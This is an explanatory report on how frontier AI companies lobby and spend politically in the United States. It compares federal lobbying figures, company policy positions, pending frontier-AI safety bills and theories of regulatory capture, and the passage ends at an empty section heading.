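# AI Company Lobbying and AI Safety Policy: How Strong It Is, and Whether Forecasters Should Assume It Can Be Constrained

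## What is AI company lobbying, and what would it mean to constrain it?

AI company lobbying is the effort by companies that build artificial intelligence to influence the laws and official decisions that affect them. The most important are the frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to write safety rules for such models. Some of the companies oppose most new regulation, some want a single federal law in place of many state laws, and some lobby for particular safety requirements.

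AI companies' influence matters because several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on governments imposing rules that the companies may resist. One is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. These proposals aim for orderly development, in which enforceable rules set the pace of AI progress so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Anyone estimating such a plan's chance of success makes some assumption about the companies' political power, even by ignoring it. How much influence do AI companies have over the safety rules that governments adopt, enforce and keep? And should forecasters assume that this influence can be constrained when they estimate whether a safety plan will be adopted and will last?

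### The forms that influence takes

In ordinary speech, lobbying can mean almost any attempt to sway a government, but US federal law defines it more narrowly. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, describes a lobbying contact as a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf about certain subjects, including legislation and policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, and the upper and political ranks of the executive branch, but not most career civil servants. "Lobbying activities" include these contacts and the research and planning intended for use in them. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying activities. Registered organizations must then file regular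 reports on their lobbying and political contributions, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog.

In June 2026, for example, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) notes in a piece for the Institute for Security and Technology. If Altman pressed the company's case in those meetings, they were lobbying contacts, and his staff's preparation for them was lobbying activity. Publishing the blueprint was not a lobbying contact. A chief executive who spends a few days a year on Capitol Hill is also not a "lobbyist" in the legal sense, since the definition covers only people who spend at least 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying over a three-month period. Political influence is a wider term that also covers election spending, advertising,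 the funding of research and advocacy, and the hiring of former officials, so the legal category leaves out much of it.

Election spending has its own rules. A corporation may not give its own money directly to a federal candidate's campaign, but it may spend without limit on independent election messages because the Supreme Court struck down the ban on such spending in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), a federal appeals court then reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, the government has no ground for capping contributions to groups that do nothing else. These groups, called super political action committees (super PACs), may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they report their donors, give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate with them. An ordinary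 PAC may accept no more than $5,000 a year from one person.

Leading the Future is the AI industry's main super PAC, and it favors rapid development and lighter regulation. By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future itself raised $25 million in the first quarter, all from the venture capital firm a16z and its two founders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also backers. None of these donors is a frontier AI company, so describing the group's money as "the labs' money" can mislead.

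Undisclosed donor money is political spending that passes through a nonprofit or company that doesn't have to name the original donor. One such nonprofit is Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the group's purpose as advertising for the industry's legislative program, especially for federal rather than state regulation. It held about $50 million in cash by August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Such a group can run advertisements that name a candidate and judge the candidate's record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", the news outlet NOTUS explains, it has to disclose only the total amount it raised each year.

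Super PACs can also hide the original source of their money. They must report who gave to them, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that these reports do not always show where a contribution originated. The industry's opponents do this too. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes groups on the safety side for routing money through a nonprofit that conceals its source.

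Much of this money goes into a dispute over preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law on the same subject. This power comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, and courts can also find preemption that a statute only implies. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI law that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Congress could instead set minimum standards and let states go further.

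Regulatory capture occurs when public rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Scholars dispute how it comes about, but the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, illustrates the danger. The bill would make the largest AI developers hire a government-licensed auditor. An auditor with only a handful of possible clients might soften its findings to keep one, and the audit requirement would then protect the companies it was meant to check. The bill's drafters evidently saw this risk, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists a yearly report to Congress on whether the auditors remain independent of the AI industry.

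### Where a rule can be stopped or weakened

A federal safety rule has to get past several decision-makers, and a company that fails to persuade one can try again with the next.

| Stage | Who acts in the United States | What can go wrong for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Members of Congress and their staff, with outside advice | Narrow definitions, high thresholds, exemptions |
| Committee | The House or Senate committees responsible for the subject | The chair never schedules a vote, or members amend the text |
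| Floor vote | The full House and Senate, on a schedule that party leaders control | Leaders hold the bill back; most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate |
| Signature | The president | A veto, which only two-thirds of both chambers can override |
| Agency rulemaking | The department that the law names | Delay, or detailed rules that ask for little |
| Enforcement | The agency, government lawyers and the courts | Few cases, small penalties, a ruling against the rule |
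| Repeal | Congress and the president, or an agency for its own rules | A later law or rule removes the requirement |

A rule has to get through every stage, so its opponents only need to block it at one. This favors whoever prefers the existing law. It would also favor a safety law once Congress had passed one, because a repeal has to get through the same stages.

The FRONTIER Act shows how much remains undecided after a bill has a name and sponsors. Obernolte and Trahan took comments on their June draft for seven weeks before introducing it, and narrowed its preemption of state law in that time. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending, after the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee on July 23. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of those eleven bills, though further along, had reached the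 House floor by mid-September. This is weak evidence of lobbying, because most bills in Congress never get a floor vote, whether or not anyone lobbies against them.

If the bill passed, lobbying would then shift to the Commerce Department. The July text gives a new under secretary 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors and minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. It also lets that official raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the law covers, so a later administration could exempt more companies without asking Congress. Companies could also try to influence the audits. Auditors would accept a company's precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the company could argue for a high estimate of the benefits. A company that breaks the transparency, reporting or auditing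 rules faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but only if the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, brings a case. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the penalty for defying such an order is up to $10 million per violation per day.

State laws go through similar stages under a legislature and a governor, but Congress can preempt them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the state's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance well beyond California.

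### The kinds of safety rule at stake

The mildest rules require companies to disclose information. A published safety plan explains how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, protects them from theft and decides whether to release them. Incident reporting requires the company to tell the government when something goes wrong; in the FRONTIER Act, this includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and loss of control over a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

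Outside audits go further because someone other than the company checks whether it follows its plan. Pre-release testing can stop a launch. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that were under discussion in early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before release. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and relies on private auditors.

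Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The draft is also the only one of the three bills that would directly limit the pace of development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them. Hashim and his co-authors think this power would be enough to ban fully automated AI research.

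Pace limits are hard to draft. Lorica (2026), who says he is cautious about new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that tunes a company's training software. He doubts that anyone could say what such a ban prohibits until the law defines the term. The objection does not rule out all pace limits, since a cap on computing power is easier to measure than "self-improvement". But if a definition is vague, lobbyists can try to shape it during both drafting and rulemaking.

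These rules differ greatly in how much they burden a company. Publishing a plan takes staff time, while a limit on pace could delay the product the whole business depends on. How companies responded to transparency laws is therefore a poor guide to how hard they would fight a slowdown, and probably understates it. Congress has not passed any of the three bills, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

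### Three meanings of "constrained"

People who say that AI lobbying can be constrained may have quite different things in mind.

Constraining lobbying may mean legally limiting what companies can do to gain influence, as the ban on corporate donations to federal candidates does. Disclosure rules are a weaker constraint, because a company can still spend as much as it likes if it files the required reports.

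They may mean that other forces outweigh the companies, which use all their legal powers and still lose. Those forces could include voters, rival donors, other industries or news of a serious accident. Much depends on salience, or how much voters notice and care about an issue. The bills of 2026 offer a possible case. The FRONTIER Act's July text would have barred states from adding new requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. By December, as Hashim and colleagues observe, none of the three leading bills preempted stronger state laws, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were promoting theirs as "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Something moved the drafters, but it may not move a majority of Congress.

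They may also mean self-restraint, where companies choose not to use the influence they have. This is different from good conduct in building AI. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on audits and internal controls, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described as a continuation of self-regulation. The first deadline, for hiring outside auditors, is December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet every deadline in the accord and still spend heavily on lobbying to keep its promises from becoming law. Support for a binding rule is better evidence of self-restraint, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports one instance, though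 a company may back a rule it can accept in order to head off a stricter one.

A forecaster can believe in one kind of constraint and doubt the others. She might think that the Supreme Court will block any serious cap on political spending and that no company will stop lobbying while its competitors continue. She might still expect public alarm after a bad enough accident to push Congress to pass a testing law. Her colleague might expect the alarm to fade within a year and put his hopes in stricter campaign finance law. Both could say that lobbying "can be constrained", yet they would give different answers to a conditional forecast, which estimates what happens if a stated condition holds. For example, if AI became a leading issue for voters but campaign finance law stayed the same, she would think a testing law likely and he would think it unlikely.

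## How much do AI companies spend on lobbying, and what do they ask for?

The AI companies that spend the most on federal lobbying are large technology companies with many other interests in Washington. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use to train their models, spent $4.9 million, seven times as much as in 2024. Companies that do little besides AI spent less. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

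| Federal lobbying, in millions of dollars | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | nearly 6 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 13.10 | 2.9 to 4.1 | 3.57 to 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | about 2.3 | 2.69 to 3 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | nearly 3 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

Sources count Alphabet's spending differently. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, gives $5.3 million for Alphabet in the second quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), which relies on CNBC, gives $3.57 million for Google. Both give the same figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, so Issue One probably includes other Alphabet businesses that file their own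 reports. The first quarter shows a similar gap. Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026) repeats an Issue One figure of $4.1 million for Alphabet, while Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $2.9 million for Google. Microsoft's first-quarter figure is its half-year total minus its second-quarter figure. The half-year total, about $5 million, comes from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

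Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the specialist AI companies. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than five times that in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's spending roughly doubled. Google and Microsoft spent about what they had in earlier years. Meta still spends several times as much as either Anthropic or OpenAI, but its total is a poor measure of its lobbying on AI rules because it also covers privacy, encryption, children's online safety and data flows between countries.

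### How a quarterly report works

Lobbying firms and companies with their own lobbyists fill in different lines of the same federal form. A firm reports its income from each client, while a company reports its expenses, which should include whatever it paid outside firms. Adding the reports together therefore counts those payments twice. Both figures are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

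Companies can also choose which definition of lobbying to use for their totals. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) chose "Method A", which follows the lobbying law. Nvidia (2026) chose "Method C", which follows the tax code. The tax code's definition includes attempts to sway state legislatures and the general public, but it covers fewer kinds of contact with the executive branch. When The Next Web says that Anthropic now outspends Nvidia, it compares totals based on somewhat different definitions.

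Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter shows how much an outsider can learn about a company's lobbying. It lists seven subject areas, from defense to health care, along with seven named lobbyists, 14 bills, and the federal budget. It also reports contacts with both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

The lobbying disclosure form does not require companies to divide their spending by subject, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's $1.97 million went to AI safety standards and how much to its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, both of which it listed. The form also has no field for a company's position on a bill. Anthropic reported lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act, under "export controls and distillation" (training one model on the outputs of another), but did not have to disclose whether it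 wanted the bill to pass.

Lobbying on safety rules is especially hard to trace while the rules are in draft. The FRONTIER Act was still a draft in June 2026, when companies had the most reason to press for changes, and Anthropic's lobbying report for that quarter doesn't list it. Any conversations about it would fall under a general entry such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

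The reports are more useful for learning who does the lobbying, because companies must list the government posts their new lobbyists have held. One of the three lobbyists Anthropic added in early 2026 had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Another had been a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026 and had earlier worked at the Defense Department.

### The third quarter of 2026

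The first published total for third-quarter lobbying looks too high. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined, up 23 percent from the second quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier. That implies they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million.

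24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report based on the official filings, puts the same three companies' total at nearly $6 million, with a record quarter for each. This total is closer to what the companies' earlier reports would suggest. POGO's percentages let readers compare the two ways of counting in three different quarters.

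| Quarter | POGO's total, stated or implied | Companies' own reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $4.7 million | $3.8 million | $0.8 million |
| April–June 2026 | $6.1 million | $4.4 million | $1.7 million |
| July–September 2026 | $7.5 million | nearly $6 million | over $1.5 million |

POGO's total is higher every time, as it would be if POGO added outside firms' income to the companies' expenses. Some of these fees can be traced. For Anthropic, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) gives $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025, while Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives $1 million. Legis1, a site that tracks filings, names three outside firms that Anthropic was paying at about that time, and their fees could explain the difference. Congress.wiki's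 *NVIDIA Corporation* shows that Nvidia paid one firm, the Nickles Group, $320,000 over four filings, or $80,000 each. Ithildin, a weaker source because it is anonymous, finds that adding three outside firms' fees raises OpenAI's total for 2023 to 2025 from about $5 million to $6.95 million. Those fees average a little over $200,000 a quarter.

Together these fees come to nearly $0.5 million a quarter, while the difference in the third quarter of 2025 was $0.8 million. Other firms or a separate filer may explain the rest. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit arm filed for $150,000 of its own in the second quarter of 2025, which would be real extra spending. Double counting is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the difference, though the traced fees don't prove it. The better figure for the third quarter of 2026 is nearly $6 million.

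Spending grew on either count. By the companies' own reports, their combined spending rose by about a third in one quarter. Since each set a record, Anthropic must have spent more than $1.97 million, Nvidia more than $1.9 million and OpenAI more than $1.2 million. Meta spent $5.9 million, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Together, the three AI specialists now spend roughly as much on lobbying as Meta.

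### What the totals leave out

The usual totals for lobbying spending cover only the federal level, but technology companies also put a lot of time and money into state and local politics (Fortune, 2026). State politics is the most important omission for safety rules, because states have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. A California filing from January 2026 lists OpenAI as the sponsor of a committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition (OpenAI, 2026). Money spent through the committee would not show up in OpenAI's federal lobbying reports.

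Trade associations also file their own lobbying reports. TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice $60,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios. These sums are small next to Meta's, but a company can support a position through an association without being named. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that OpenAI is a partner of one such group, Chamber of Progress. An association's report does not show how much each member paid toward a particular campaign.

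Advertising and most funded research go unreported as well, and so does much strategic advice. A former official who tells a company which senator to approach and what to offer need not register as a lobbyist if she never contacts the senator herself. Companies sometimes disclose more than the law requires. Nvidia, for example, promises a semiannual report on its political contributions. But voluntary reports vary by company, and a company can stop publishing them.

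Election spending is the largest sum missing from the lobbying totals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

Other published totals overstate AI companies' lobbying because they include everyone who lobbies about AI, which would include a hospital chain or a record label that hires a lobbyist to discuss it. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) describes a Public Citizen report that found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, mostly for corporate clients. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth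 quarter.

These broad estimates are also hard to compare with one another. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Government later put AI-related lobbying at more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the supposed record at the end of that year, so the two analyses must have counted different things. AI lobbying has also spread beyond the frontier companies. More than 100 organizations, many of them small startups, hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in early 2026.

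### How small the sums are

Even Meta's record lobbying budget is tiny compared with its revenue and capital spending. Meta reported about $201 billion in revenue for 2025 and spent about 13 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of it. Its reported capital spending was about $72 billion, mostly on data centers and equipment. The year's lobbying budget equals a little over three hours of that spending.

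AI companies' spending on lobbying may not stay at its present level. Current spending mostly reflects what they have thought worth spending on the laws Congress has considered so far, few of which would have cost them much. If a proposed law threatened to delay a major product by even a few weeks, a company could increase its lobbying budget tenfold and investors would hardly notice.

Lobbying spending is also a poor measure of access. In July 2025 Axios noted that Nvidia, then valued at $4 trillion, was winning major concessions in Washington while spending less on lobbying than other technology giants. It spent $620,000 that spring quarter. A president who wants American chips to dominate the world market will talk to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, however much the company spends on lobbyists. Issue One lists Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen among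 the administration's advisers on AI policy. Advice they give the president in that role would not be identifiable in their companies' lobbying totals.

Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about two for every three members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 and Meta had 86. A congressional office may have one or two people who follow technology along with several other subjects, so a company that can send a specialist for each bill has a bigger advantage than you would expect from the dollar totals.

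### What each company asks for

OpenAI's stated position has changed the most. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, it asked for relief from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In June 2026 it still supported a voluntary approach. According to Revolving Door Project (2026), a group critical of corporate influence, OpenAI backed and helped shape an executive order that lets companies submit models for a cybersecurity evaluation lasting up to 30 days before release. That same month it published its blueprint for a federal law, and it has since backed a measure that would require independent audits.

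In November 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory "speed limits" on AI development. This is a much larger request than an audit, since a limit on pace could hold back the company's main product. A company might still want one for commercial reasons. If OpenAI slowed down alone, it would lose customers and staff to competitors, while a legal limit would slow every company the law reached. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also face antitrust problems. According to Gold's headline, AI labs discussed antitrust in their third-quarter lobbying, though they may have had mergers or investigations in mind.

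The proposal's value depends on details that lobbying could settle later. A speed limit needs a measure, such as computing power or a model's test scores, and someone has to set the number. OpenAI could sincerely support a limit while arguing for a level it would not reach for years. It could also want the limit to cover model releases but not use inside the company, where AI already helps with research. The SAFE AI Act, the House draft that would let a government testing center require limits on capability growth, gives OpenAI a specific text to accept or reject. Support for that power, or for something equally enforceable, would be far stronger evidence than support for speed limits in general. The company's next lobbying report, due in January 2027, could show whether it lobbied on the draft, but not which side it took.

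Anthropic asks for safety rules and tighter limits on exports of advanced chips. In its proposals for the AI Action Plan, it also urged the government to build up its ability to test models for national security risks. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules, saying the country needs "flexible regulation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The gift was nearly four times Anthropic's total lobbying spending since 2023, which the Washington Examiner put at about $5.1 million.

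Anthropic's requests often serve its business as well. Chip controls may well protect national security, as Anthropic says, but they also slow its Chinese competitors. Rules against distillation would make it harder for other companies to copy its models cheaply. Some of its lobbying has little to do with safety legislation. Its first-quarter report covered military procurement, "supply chain risk" and its acceptable use policy, all part of the Pentagon dispute, along with energy permits and the Census Bureau's budget.

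Google's position is closer to a traditional technology company's. In its 2025 comments on the Action Plan, it asked for a national framework to override differing state laws, freedom to train models on publicly available copyrighted material, and export controls that would not disadvantage American cloud companies. It also argued that developers should not generally be responsible for harm that others cause with their models. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that Google lobbied on at least a dozen federal AI and children's safety bills in the last quarter of 2025.

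Meta has opposed state AI rules and defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and modify them. Open developers would struggle to comply with a law that held them responsible for every modified copy. Meta's most contentious lobbying has been on children's safety. Issue One accuses Meta of working behind the scenes to add a provision to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns against large technology companies, so its account needs some caution. If it is accurate, the provision would have ended thousands of lawsuits against the industry.

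Nvidia mainly wants to sell chips abroad. In January 2025 it publicly attacked the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports country by country. Its lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025, as reproduced by the investor site Quiver Quantitative, lists the Chip Security Act, the annual defense bill and changes to the export regulations. Nvidia has no frontier model business on the scale of OpenAI's or Google's, so a rule on safety plans or incident reporting would barely affect it, but a firm limit on the pace of AI development would reduce its customers' need for chips.

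The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) spent $650,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.3 million in the third, although its lobbying reports also cover digital assets and money-laundering rules. In December 2025, it proposed a framework for federal legislation that would punish harmful uses of AI, leave model development mostly alone, and block state laws that regulate development. The political groups it backs have the same aim (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

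### Where public statements and lobbying diverge

The clearest tension in what AI companies ask for is that some call for regulation while trying to stop states from regulating. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the largest technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among those pushing for a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Several of these companies have also said they want AI regulation, but they say 50 different sets of rules would be costly to follow and one national standard would work better.

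That explanation is partly reasonable. A startup would struggle to track dozens of state laws, and a model released in one state is available in all of them. A bill that blocks state laws and sets a strong national standard would give companies the consistency they ask for while still regulating them. But if Congress blocks state laws first and promises a standard later, the companies will already have what they want and will have less reason to help pass one. A company's position on a bill that preempts state law without replacing it is therefore a better test of its intentions than its general statements about regulation.

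Support for regulation can also be self-interested. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the industry has no need to capture AI regulation because big companies created it. The long-standing worry is that a large company can afford auditors and compliance staff that a small competitor can't, so a costly rule may protect its market. This is a fair objection to licensing every developer, but it has less force against the FRONTIER Act, which exempts smaller companies. It would also be strange to call a limit on OpenAI's own pace a favor to OpenAI, unless the limit were set so high that it never applied.

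### Whether the industry is one lobby

AI companies want different things from regulation, though some critics speak as if they all wanted the same thing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Carney makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the companies are writing the regulations themselves. Each describes part of the industry fairly well, but Anthropic's $20 million gift shows that Steinhauser's claim is not literally true, and POGO also reports that some companies favor more oversight.

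Most of the companies want cheaper energy and faster permits for data centers, and several want favorable copyright rules and a single federal standard. Of the 324 lobbyists that Issue One counted, 31 work at private firms that represent two or more of the six companies. On issues like these, it makes sense to treat the companies as one powerful lobby.

Anthropic and Nvidia have both reported lobbying on the Chip Security Act, and they have taken opposite sides in the wider argument over export controls. Adding their budgets together, as POGO does, gives a fair measure of how much AI companies lobby, but is misleading about the pressure for or against any particular rule. A forecaster who treated the whole $6 million as opposition to safety legislation would wrongly count Anthropic's share.

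Frontier safety rules fall in between. Anthropic supports some binding rules, OpenAI now says it supports even mandatory limits on speed, and a16z opposes most rules on development. This split helps a bill's sponsors, who can point to companies that say they could accept it. But it may not help enough, because opponents have to stop a bill at only one stage, and a single well-connected company might do that even while its competitors lobby for the bill. The companies' positions could also converge as the rules get stricter, since no frontier company has yet had to decide whether to support a specific, enforceable limit that would delay its next model.

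## How does lobbying change what governments do?

Company lobbyists mostly try to influence what officials know, which problems officials have time for, and what officials expect to happen if they oppose an industry. Companies seldom buy votes outright. Little of the lobbyists' influence leaves a public record, and researchers who compare lobbying budgets with the laws that follow usually find only a weak relationship.

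### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler reasoned that a government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or keeping prices high. Politicians need votes and money, which an organized industry can supply. Established companies may therefore ask for regulation themselves.

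This theory rests on an argument about collective action that Mancur Olson made in 1965. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion, three times what the companies would lose. But each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon lobbying for $10. Five companies can also coordinate far more easily than 300 million people.

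Frontier AI fits Olson's argument fairly well, since the companies are few and rich, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. But the companies disagree with one another, and a few wealthy donors pay for AI safety advocacy that ordinary citizens would never organize.

Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that burden newcomers. Later scholars extended the idea to rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues say that capture occurs only if a policy harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. By this definition, successful lobbying for a good law is not capture. The definition also makes capture hard to prove, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation.

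### What AI policy experts have seen

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, four of them in Europe and Britain. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, along with academics, researchers and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. Interviewees looked at a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

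| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and access that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems, or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
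| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events, close ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, and favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

These numbers reflect what informed outsiders noticed, which may differ from what changed policy. Donations would probably rank higher today, since the interviews took place before the AI industry had its own super PACs. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly worried that companies would get weak rules or none.

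### Donations and help for allies

The evidence that companies can buy legislators' votes with campaign donations is weak. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) reviewed earlier research and found that donations seemed to sway legislators about as often as they had no effect. Groups also tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, so legislators who vote a donor's way might have done so without the donation. Researchers have had more success linking donations to access and to legislators' work in committee, where members decide how hard to push a bill.

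Lobbyists also spend most of their time with allies, which would make little sense if their job were to change minds. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered an explanation in 2006, calling lobbying a "legislative subsidy". A member of Congress cares about more issues than her staff can handle. A lobbyist who shares her view on one of them brings research, draft text and a count of likely votes. Pursuing that issue then takes her less time, so she works on it more. Her opinion hasn't changed, but Congress does more work on the lobbyist's issue and less on others.

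Leech and colleagues describe how, in 1999, a telecommunications company and two trade associations asked a junior member of the House to lead an effort to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills. They would organize the campaign and handle the press, and he would get credit for a popular tax cut. The bill had no organized opponents and passed the House with only two votes against it. The lobbyists' help had taken the proposal a long way, but they couldn't control the Senate's schedule, and the bill ran out of time there.

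In AI policy, a legislator who already thinks regulation will slow innovation can get draft amendments and expert briefings from company staff at short notice. One who wants strict safety rules needs similar help from someone else, and may get less of it because the large companies employ so many lobbyists. This could happen even if neither legislator would trade a vote for a donation.

### Control of technical information

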